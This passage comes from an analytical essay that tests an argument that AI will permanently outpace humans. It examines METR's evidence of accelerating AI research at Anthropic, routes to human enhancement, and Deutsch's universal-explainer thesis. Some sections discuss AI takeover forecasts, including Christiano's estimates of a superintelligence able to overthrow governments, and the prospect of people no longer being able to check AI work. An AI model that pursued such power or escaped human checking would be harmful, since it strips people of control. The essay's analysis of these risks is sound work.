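The gap would stop growing on every task that matters only if all those tasks had low ceilings. Chalmers finds it implausible that human intelligence is already at or near a limit. Some tasks, such as the coin toss, have low ceilings, but scientific research and breaking into computer systems have no known ceiling close to human ability. AI's lead will probably stop growing at different times on different tasks, and on some tasks that will not be soon.

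### What the measurements show

METR's 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the doublings have come faster since 2024. On that scale, growth has been at least exponential. But METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours with the tasks it had. To find a system's 50% horizon, METR needs enough tasks that the system fails about half the time. If the system completes nearly all of them, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. A November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and that this improvement is getting harder to measure.

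Another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many test results into one score. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own version. METR spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data. It found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Overall, METR estimates that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, but it thinks the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

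Models that Anthropic has not released greatly affect this result. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could argue that 2026 brought a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Outsiders who rely on released products may therefore learn of an acceleration months late.

The evidence that AI caused the change is less direct. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the argument that a hiring spree, a new store of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI, though it considers that number very uncertain.

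Anthropic's own accounts of how much AI contributes to its research had seemed to conflict. Chan and colleagues report that AI did 1% of the company's research and development largely on its own in March 2026, with only broad human supervision, and 26% by August. Anthropic says Claude "leads" this work. Yet in its August risk report, the company said it did not believe AI had doubled the pace of its progress.

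The two statements are compatible. If 26% of the work had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, the work as a whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. METR nevertheless concluded that the August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

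Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Those using the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and in May it had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey (METR, 2026). But a twelvefold gain for each person could still be consistent with a twofold gain for the company if staff work had taken up about 55% of the time and the rest was waiting that AI did not shorten.

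METR's assessment has other weaknesses. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress in the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that finding. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to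 tell exactly how much.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A doubling of the pace does not show that *p* is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI research is to an acceleration that would continue without more staff or computing power. They calculate that this would require a one-point rise in the Epoch index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect has been 9% since coding agents arrived, though they think it is increasing.

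On these figures, the feedback has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Each gain leads to another 60% as large, then one 36% as large, and so on, for a total of two and a half times the original gain. Feedback that cannot sustain itself could therefore still more than double the pace of progress, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic. If its strength rose to 90%, the total would be ten times the original gain, and at 100% the total would grow without limit.

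The estimate predates METR's findings and is much less exact than its percentages make it look. In a note on the paper published by METR (2026), two of the co-authors describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including data shortages and gains confined to AI research itself, but say they cannot rule out one that is both rapid and long.

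Gains confined to AI research would matter less to everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones did not, much as Chalmers allowed for programming and other abilities. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the interview's topics why the companies' revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled. Slowing revenue growth is only a hint of such a split, because revenue also depends on prices, competition and the supply of chips.

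### How soon

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and now heads the Alignment Research Center, expects AI to pull away very soon. In the first of his three Hinton Lectures, which he gave in November 2026 and published as text with Wiblin, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He expects AI to begin automating AI research, as it has already automated much of mathematics, and capabilities to rise much faster within a year or two. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he says that if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance within a year of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government.

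His main comparison is with mathematics. He argued in the second lecture that AI-driven advances in October 2026 had surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning, the field that produces AI, went the same way. He conceded that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). This is a large concession because a mathematician, human or machine, can often test an idea by reasoning alone, while testing a new training method usually requires training a model. Christiano also said in the first lecture that no quantitative model supports any particular probability of a takeover, and that every such number is a subjective opinion.

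Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, are more cautious. They report that some tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long AI research projects at mid-2028, and they think full automation of AI research within a few years should be taken seriously. They agree with Cunningham and colleagues that AI had not yet made research productive enough to start an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project gives a firmer date in the title of its November 2026 update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which is listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

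AI progress this year has outpaced the slower forecasts. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. Still, reaching superintelligence within a year would take more than the doubling that METR found. Cotra derives such a date from what she calls a naive extrapolation, which holds only if the acceleration compounds, and nobody outside the AI companies can yet tell whether it does.

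### A growing gap and a lasting one

Suppose AI improves until 2030 and then reaches a permanent ceiling. Premise 2 would be false from then on, but people might be no better off. If the ceiling were above anything a human brain could reach, people could never catch up, so premise 3 could still be true. A reviewer who lost the ability to follow AI's work in 2029 would not regain it just because AI stopped improving in 2030, and that would be enough for premise 4 to hold.

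The same is true of income and power. An employer who has replaced staff with a cheaper system has no reason to hire them back when the system stops improving. Clerks who did sums for a living lost their jobs to machines that were already perfectly accurate. Premise 5 therefore requires only a large enough gap, and premise 6 requires that gap to last until the loss is irreversible.

AI has to keep improving only if people are improving too, since they would otherwise narrow its lead. The rest of the argument would still work if premise 2 said only that AI will get far enough ahead and stay there. This weaker premise is much harder to refute, because diminishing returns and bottlenecks count against it only if they stop AI before people become unable to check its work or compete with it for jobs.

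A halt above that point would still help people by giving them time. Those who check AI's work could spend ten years studying one system instead of starting again every few months on a more capable one.

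## Whether people can raise their own abilities fast enough

Premise 3 is that people cannot raise their own abilities fast enough to close the capability gap. Vinge expected amplifying human intelligence to be easier than building an intelligent machine, but engineers have since made far more progress on the machines.

The brain has some physical disadvantages compared with computer hardware. Neurons seldom fire more than a few hundred times a second, whereas a computer chip goes through billions of cycles. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, and light travels through an optical fibre about two million times faster. A developer can make an AI system bigger by adding more chips, but the size of a human brain is limited at birth because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis.

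Even a bigger brain might not think faster. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that mammals' brains grew several thousandfold over evolution while the frequencies of their brain rhythms hardly changed. Jiang cites the neuroscientist György Buzsáki's suggestion that the speed of muscles explains this. Muscle proteins are much the same in all mammals, so a brain gains little by sending commands faster than muscles can respond.

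Each generation of people also has to learn everything again. A surgeon spends about 25 years in education and training, and her children inherit none of the skill. A developer that has trained an AI system can copy it onto thousands of computers.

### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the speed of human thought and action. It counts the different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys, and expresses the result in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

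A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, which means she transmits about 10 bits a second.

Slow fingers do not seem to explain the low figure. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied a scrambled cube for about 5.5 seconds before he put on the blindfold and began turning it. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second.

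Ten bits a second is a rough figure. The same survey includes estimates of 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) adds that the figure for speech is about the same in 17 languages, because languages spoken faster carry less information per syllable. But even 45 bits a second is tiny compared with the roughly one billion that the senses gather.

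Critics say the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, updated ten times a second. But Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which include most of the work in which people compete with AI.

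The estimated rate limits how much people can take in. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits every second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. They estimate that the brain's connections could hold up to 50 terabytes, so storage is not what limits them. The rate does not measure how good a thought is, however. A jury that returns a verdict after a month of evidence conveys a single bit, and people could become wiser without transmitting any more.

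### Education, drugs and genes

Education is the only form of enhancement that has already worked on a large scale. Average IQ scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, and researchers usually credit a mix of schooling, nutrition and health. The rise has since stalled or reversed in several rich countries. Better schools could still help a lot, but most children who start school at five under a reform now would not enter the workforce until the 2040s.

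Drugs can improve people's abilities within hours, but only slightly. Caffeine and stronger stimulants can keep tired people alert, but no known drug turns an average mathematician into an outstanding one.

Embryo selection could raise intelligence before birth. A couple creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation, a laboratory scores each one's DNA for variants associated with intelligence, and the couple chooses the highest scorer. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated the gain by assuming that the genetic part of IQ varies among one couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The expected gain is then how far the best of several embryos drawn at random from this distribution would, on average, exceed the mean.

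| Embryos to choose from | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 |

Having a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain, and most couples are lucky to get ten. The table also assumes a perfect DNA test. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that, with the methods of 2016 and 2017, a couple could gain at most 9 IQ points from ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulates 100,000 families and finds a gain of about 6 points. For comparison, one person's scores on two tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average. The simulation's result is consistent with the earlier finding by Karavani, Zuk and colleagues that this kind of screening has limited use.

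A gain of six IQ points across a whole population would still be worthwhile, since it equals about two decades of the twentieth-century rise in scores. Shulman and Bostrom expected effects over 50 years to be "significant (but likely not drastic)". Much larger gains might come from making eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory could then select and breed several generations of embryos before anyone was born, but nobody has yet had a child this way.

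Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so parents would not be limited to the variants they carry. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and went to prison for it. He had tried to alter one gene to protect the children against HIV. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and geneticists often cannot tell which of several neighbouring variants is responsible for an effect. A large gain in intelligence would probably take hundreds of edits without a harmful mistake, and there is no evidence from people to show how large the gain would be.

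### Seventy-five doublings

Both genetic methods, selection and editing, take a generation. Suppose the people born after either procedure start their careers at 25. By some recent estimates, METR's time horizon doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double 75 times in those 25 years.

Seventy-five doublings would multiply a 16-hour horizon by about 38 billion trillion, to about five billion times the age of the universe. No task is that long, so the result cannot be a forecast. One of the limits on AI progress would stop the doublings long before the seventy-fifth. IQ points and task lengths are also on different scales, so subtracting one improvement from the other would be meaningless.

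The arithmetic does illustrate how far apart the two rates are. If the doublings stopped after two years, the horizon would be 64 times as long, while a child born at the start would still be learning to talk. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, there would be about 43 doublings in a generation.

Genetic enhancement could matter more if AI stopped improving at a level that an improved human brain could also reach. Several generations of selection might then close the gap, even if each generation gained only a few points. Premise 3 is therefore much easier to defend for the next 30 years than for the next 1,000.

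### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface could work in adults, so nobody would have to wait for a child to grow up. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, uses a surgical robot to stitch threads of electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. Software turns the recorded activity into commands for a computer. Participants begin by trying to move a hand to control a cursor, and within minutes many can move the cursor without thinking about the hand.

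Neuralink's trials have grown quickly from a small base. Reuters reported 21 participants in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September. In May, a former police sergeant with the paralysing disease ALS became the 26th person to receive an implant, according to Teslarati's *Police sergeant recounts his Neuralink journey with Elon Musk's brain chip*.

Neuralink says that able-bodied people transmit 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026), which compiles the company's announcements, reports that several participants in its brain-implant trials have reached that range and that one exceeded 10 in his first week. Others have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, while the average typist in a large Finnish study managed 51. These results are remarkable for paralysed people, but they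 only bring them close to ordinary human performance. No health authority has approved a Neuralink device.

The company's next target is also a human benchmark, the conversational speed of 140 words a minute, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). That is about 12 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's method for typing.

Other companies hope to avoid surgery. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, started with $252 million and plans to communicate with neurons through molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, as Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026) reports. According to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, a commercial product could take years or decades, and Neuralink plans to start putting implants in healthy people by 2030. Oreskovic's *AI visionary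 Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) reports that Kurzweil, an inventor, has become an adviser to Subsense, whose proposed interface uses nanoparticles inhaled through the nose.

Adding electrodes to a brain-computer interface will not necessarily let people say more. Jiang distinguishes between the signals an interface can record, the information a computer can decode from them, and what the person means to express. A speech implant may pick up a word that the user is reading silently or has decided not to say, so the user has to select or confirm the intended word. Better decoding can remove many of these choices, but as it improves, the user's own decisions take up a growing share of the remaining time.

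Sending skills into a brain is hard for a different reason. A pianist's ability depends on how her brain works with her own hands and ears, so copying her brain activity into someone else would not make him a pianist. Stimulation might still help him learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could one day write purely factual knowledge into a brain, which would help a lawyer more than a pianist.

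Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". Jiang is more cautious, because every existing measurement comes from people using their natural bodies. Faster streams of thought might exist inside the brain, which experiments would have to test. But the performance of the blindfolded cube solvers is evidence against thought being much faster than existing measurements show.

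### Copying the brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid the brain's speed limit by reproducing the brain's workings in a computer. This goes further than imitating a person's behavior. A language model trained on a woman's diary might write convincingly in her style, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event the diary left out. A faithful emulation of her brain would remember the event if she did, and would otherwise recognize that it had no memory of it.

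Brain emulation is the only route to enhancement that might match the speed of AI, but it is also the furthest from working. An emulated person who thought 1,000 times as fast as a biological one could do 25 years' work in about nine days. She could also make copies of herself.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) finds that no team has simultaneously recorded more than 90% of any animal's individual neurons. The best results cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a tiny worm's nervous system. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain, but their largest detailed map of human brain tissue covers about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a human brain. They have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in that map.

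Some of the obstacles come from the scale of the human brain. A detailed scan of one brain would take up at least two billion terabytes. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At that price, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish.

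Working out what the wiring does is harder than mapping it. Researchers can take as long as they need to map dead tissue, but they have to record activity in a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recording to remain extremely difficult in whole mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to infer a human brain's activity largely from its structure, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so more money and staff could speed up the work considerably.

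### The case for merging

Advocates of merging with machines can accept that the brain is slow. Their best argument is that people don't need to outpace AI if it becomes part of them. A merged person would improve whenever the AI did, just as someone with a calculator does arithmetic faster when the calculator gets faster.

Musk has said that Neuralink's long-term purpose is symbiosis with AI and that people "have a bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow. Altman wrote in 2017 that humans and AI might merge between 2025 and 2075, and he considered this the best case for humanity's survival alongside superintelligence, according to Inc. Russia. Kurzweil has predicted for decades that people will extend their minds with computers connected to their brains. On this view, people who merge with AI don't need to compete with it or rely on its goodwill.

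Musk's argument assumes that people could express their thoughts faster than their fingers allow. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". They predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

But even ten bits a second might be enough to direct a great deal of work if something capable is doing it. A Rubik's cube solver makes only a few high-level choices a second, and her nerves, muscles and practised habits turn each one into a complicated movement. AI could turn a person's choices into much more complicated actions. In October 2026 Neuralink described a trial participant who can think "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, which an AI agent carries out on his computer. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* reports that the company presents this as a first glimpse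 of what a faster connection would allow.

### The slow part of the system

The main objection is that the biological part of a merged system limits its speed. Suppose the machine works for one second and the person then takes one second to decide what comes next, so each round takes two seconds. If the machine becomes 1,000 times as fast, a round still takes just over one second. A rival system without the human decision would finish each round in a thousandth of a second.

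The merged person could avoid the delay by deciding less often. She might set a goal in the morning and let the machine do everything else until evening. But she would then have to trust it to understand the goal and pursue it honestly, as people who give tasks to AI agents do today. A connection inside her skull would do little to help her check what the machine had done. In that case, merging would barely change whether people can keep pace with AI (premise 4).

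Competition would also pressure a person who had merged with an AI to hand it more decisions. Zheng and Meister imagine that once the last human driver retires, engineers will rebuild roads for machines that think far faster than people. Humans would then have to keep off them, just as snails should keep off motorways. A merged person who insisted on making her own decisions might likewise be too slow for a financial market.

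The objection is weaker where speed doesn't matter. A couple choosing where to live gain nothing by deciding in a millisecond, and voters could reasonably refuse to let a faster system choose their government. In such cases people can keep their own slower deliberation because they value it, as long as nobody who skips it can take the decision away from them.

### Who would be catching up

Even successful enhancement might not help the people who had fallen behind. Parents who select an embryo for intelligence do not become more intelligent themselves. If only a minority could afford implants, everyone else would be behind both AI and the people who had them.

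Emulation also raises the question of whether the copy is the same person. Mapping a brain in enough detail destroys it, and current methods begin after death. The original person has caught up only if the emulation continues her life. If it is a new, very capable being with her memories, she has died without catching up. Philosophers have not settled which description is right, and the answer matters greatly to anyone thinking of volunteering.

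If a few humans became as capable as AI, it would matter less to the rest of humanity. To an ordinary worker, a thousand fast copies of a brilliant engineer would be much the same as a thousand AI systems. The copies might be kinder to people because they remembered being human, but people do not always treat one another well. Premise 3 would be false in one sense, but it may still be true of people in general.

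### Whether AI could speed up enhancement

AI might make all of these methods arrive sooner. It already helps with brain mapping, where better automatic tracing of neurons has greatly reduced human labour and cost. OpenAI has agreed to supply AI models to speed up Merge Labs' research. If AI could do decades of neuroscience in a few years, today's slow progress would be a poor guide to how quickly people could raise their abilities.

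This would refute premise 3 only if AI first became good enough to transform neuroscience, researchers then had time to test the results on people and make them widely available, and people kept control of AI throughout. A child with edited genes would still need about 25 years to mature. An implant might need only a few years of trials, so interfaces are more promising than genetics if AI is advancing quickly.

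AI that speeds up research on human enhancement could also speed up research on AI. Developers can test a new training method on a computer and copy it to every machine that needs it, whereas surgeons have to implant a new device in one patient at a time. Faster research would therefore probably improve AI before it improves people. Enhancement has the best chance of keeping pace if AI becomes very good at biology while remaining limited elsewhere, or if developers hold back their most capable systems while the medical work catches up.

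## Whether some things are beyond human understanding

Human neurons are slow, human skulls are small, and people take in only about ten bits a second. These are limits of degree, which a person could make up for by living long enough. But AI might also think in ways that people could never follow, however long they had. A dog that lived for a million years would still not learn algebra. If people stand in the same relation to AI, part of the capability gap is a difference in kind, and no amount of explanation would let them keep up.

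The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated these possibilities in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence may be no faster than a person but is vastly more intelligent, as people are more intelligent than other animals. Bostrom doubts that adding more minds can always make up for lower quality, since an office building full of hack writers might never produce a novel as good as Proust's.

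David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, thinks a lasting gap in quality between human and AI understanding is impossible. If he is right, people with enough time and the right equipment can understand any explanation.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, answers the worry that people will be to AI as insects are to people. His argument, filled out from his interviews, goes like this:

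1. All thinking is computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is a universal computer.
4. Technology can supply whatever speed and memory the brain lacks.
5. So people can think anything that any other mind can think, and no explanation is closed to them.

Computers are universal, so a laptop can imitate a 1980s games console and, with enough memory and time, could imitate a supercomputer. A person with a pencil and enough paper can also carry out any program by following its instructions one at a time. Deutsch told the podcaster Sam Harris in *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016) that people have been adding to their speed and memory for thousands of years, through language, writing and now computers. He expects brain implants to continue the process.

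The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, "just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory". Deutsch replied in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a passage reproduced in the online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*. If chimpanzees and people lack only speed and memory, he argues, computers can supply both for people. If people lack something that no machine could supply, then the world is not explicable, and believing that is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". On that view, he argues, people might as well have kept the Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Persephone has gone to the underworld.

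The second half of this reply is weaker than the first, because someone can think that a superhuman mind could explain what people cannot without thinking that the world is inexplicable. Chimpanzees can't understand gravity, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch is right that once we accept a realm that only superhumans can explain, we can put anything we like in it. That is a good reason to distrust claims that a particular subject is incomprehensible, but it doesn't show that no such subject exists.

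Deutsch also conceded to Harris that a chimpanzee's brain could probably hold the knowledge of how to learn a language, but that nobody could put it there without surgery. A brain with good enough hardware can therefore still be unable to learn something because it lacks a program that no teacher can install, and people might lack such a program too.

He answers that people, unlike chimpanzees, can create new explanations, including explanations of how to learn. He calls them universal explainers and thinks they gained this ability in a single jump, with no intermediate stage of being able to explain some things but not others. He says this is only a tentative assumption, which he makes because he knows of no plausible argument against it. The theory of computation does not establish it, so the most important step in his argument is a conjecture about minds.

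### The case for closure

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides questions into problems, which people can hope to solve, and mysteries, which they cannot. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires turning at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky thinks people, who are also animals, should expect to have similar limits. He points out that the inborn structure that lets a child learn a language from scraps of speech also makes countless other possible languages unlearnable. On this view, people can understand some things so well only because the structure of their minds prevents them from understanding others.

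The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued similarly that if a mind's inborn structure restricts the concepts it can form, there will be thoughts it cannot think. Colin McGinn, another philosopher, named this condition *cognitive closure* in 1989 and proposed consciousness as an example. People learn about their experiences by introspection, which doesn't reveal neurons, and about their brains through the senses, which don't reveal what pain feels like, even with a brain scan. McGinn thinks people build all their concepts from these two sources, so they cannot form the concept that would explain how the brain gives rise to experience, though a different kind of mind might form it easily.

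Deutsch told Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that anyone who calls something impossible has to explain why, and that accusing people of hubris is not an explanation. Mathematicians meet this standard when they prove that no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. McGinn at least tries to meet it, but his explanation assumes that concepts come from introspection and the senses. Deutsch thinks they begin as guesses, which people then criticise and test. Physicists, for example, use curved spacetime to explain gravity, though nobody has ever seen it.

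Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* sides with Rees on the limits of human understanding, arguing that natural selection designed people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. Deutsch explains how selection could still have produced a general ability to understand things. In his account, early humans who wanted to copy someone making a fire had to guess why that person was cutting a groove in a piece of wood. The ability to guess explanations spread because it helped people copy their elders, and people later used it to explain stars.

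Those early humans then made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. Deutsch thinks their brains were already good enough, and blames cultures that punished new ideas. If he is right, even a very long failure to understand something is poor evidence that humans can't understand it. But it also means that people can have an unlimited capacity to understand and get nothing from it in their lifetimes.

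Patel tested the argument on differences between living people. He cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults had the lowest level of literacy, with some unable to total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could understand quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, if they wanted to enough and acquired the culture that goes with it. Patel objected that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs, which suggests that biology matters. Deutsch replied that their adoptive parents might all be responding to some trait that nobody has identified, which is possible but not very persuasive. A better reply would be that inherited differences in intelligence are differences in speed and memory, which Deutsch's argument already allows for.

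### Working out a superhuman answer by hand

Suppose a drug company asks a superhuman AI system whether a new heart drug is safe to take with alcohol, and the system correctly answers no. A clerk then repeats its reasoning by hand, using a ledger of all the system's stored numbers and a rule book that lists which ones to multiply and add. After a very long time, she reaches the same answer.

She has understood every multiplication, and if she knows that the system is reliable, she also has a good reason to believe the answer. But she can't tell from the ledger that the calculation was about medicine, let alone say what alcohol does to the drug. If someone asks about half the dose, she has to start again on the first page.

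Rees makes the same objection to Deutsch in Confluence's *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*. He grants that any process is computable, but says computing something does not give a person insight into it. His example is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape that a few lines of code can draw. A number *c* belongs to the set if the results never grow without limit when you start from zero and repeatedly square the latest result and add *c*. If *c* is −1, the results alternate between −1 and 0 forever, so −1 belongs. If *c* is 1, they go 1, 2, 5, 26 and keep growing, so 1 does not. Anyone can follow this rule, but nobody could picture the shape from the rule alone.

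Deutsch can agree about the clerk, because he draws the same distinction. In *The Fabric of Reality*, he imagines that an alien gives us an oracle that predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. It could predict that a spaceship would explode on take-off, but it couldn't tell the engineers how to prevent the explosion. For that, they would have to understand how the ship worked.

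On Deutsch's view, the clerk needs a different program, one that runs in her own mind, such as a pharmacology course that explains what alcohol does to the drug. If the AI system has an explanation, somebody could in principle teach it to her, because an explanation is information. If the system merely calculates, it understands no more than she does. Understanding also doesn't always require a picture. Mathematicians have proved that the Mandelbrot set is all in one piece, even though they can't visualise all its detail.

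The clerk's failure therefore doesn't refute Deutsch, but it shows that universal computation doesn't guarantee understanding by itself, since she can compute everything the system computes without gaining any of its understanding. The claim that a suitable course of lessons always exists rests on his conjecture about universal explainers.

Deutsch likes to quote Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. One participant in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* accepts this but says that the understanding may then belong to the person and the pencil together. When Einstein worked on paper, the important results went back into his head, where he could reason with them further, whereas a clerk's results stay in the ledger. The participant thinks that if someone slowly added better hardware to his brain, so that it became part of his mind, his future self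 might come to understand anything. But that future self might be unable to explain it to his present self, just as he couldn't explain semiconductor physics to a child in kindergarten.

### Too long for a life, too much for a mind

The clerk would also run out of time. If the system performed a trillion steps for each word of its answer, and she did one step a second without sleeping, each word would take her about 32,000 years.

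Deutsch accepts that time limits what people can do. He told Patel that nobody could solve some cases of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a number of cities, within the age of the universe. With 30 cities, a computer that checked a billion routes a second would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe to try them all. But better ideas can replace much of this computation. Modern programs solve the problem for 30 cities almost at once because they rule out huge numbers of routes without checking them. Deutsch makes a similar point about astronomers, who understand the motions of the planets through one theory and do not need to memorise the observations.

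Some knowledge may not shrink so much. Deutsch told Harris to suppose an alien wanted to teach us something that took up a terabyte, which he supposed was more than a brain could hold. He said we could enhance our brains. But at ten bits a second, a person would need about 25,000 years to take in a terabyte, so extra storage would not be enough. His reply works only if technology can also speed up thought, and existing brain implants have not done that.

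An explanation might also require someone to hold too many ideas in mind at once. Most people can manage only about four separate items. Notes can store the rest, but a reader who looks at them one at a time may never see how they fit together.

People often get round this by inventing a concept that combines many items into one. Rees gives a good example in Confluence. Nobody could follow all the molecules in a river, but engineers understand its flow through ideas such as viscosity and turbulence. Rees still argues that some things are beyond human understanding, and he suspects that very complex systems, such as our own brains, will be among the first things we fail to understand.

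A combining concept may not always exist. A hundred genes that all affect one another form 4,950 pairs. If each pair interacted in its own way, any short summary would leave out something important. Deutsch could say that an AI system tracking all the pairs would have no explanation either, only a very large table. His claim about explanations would still hold, but the system could use the table to choose the right treatment when no doctor could. AI may therefore gain a large lead over people in areas where there is little to explain.

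Even if people can understand every explanation, they may not do so soon enough to keep pace with AI. Ross Dawson's *The most dangerous idea ever is that humans will be vastly transcended by AI* relies on Deutsch to argue that people will not be left behind, but adds that they may need brain-computer interfaces to keep up. If they do, his optimism depends on human enhancement, which has been progressing much more slowly than AI.

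Deutsch's view matters more to whether a loss of understanding would be permanent. If AI stopped improving and he was right, people could eventually understand everything in its work that had an explanation, even if it took centuries. If Chomsky was right, they might never understand some of it. That would support the wider argument only if income, influence or control depended on the subjects people couldn't understand.

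### Checkable before comprehensible

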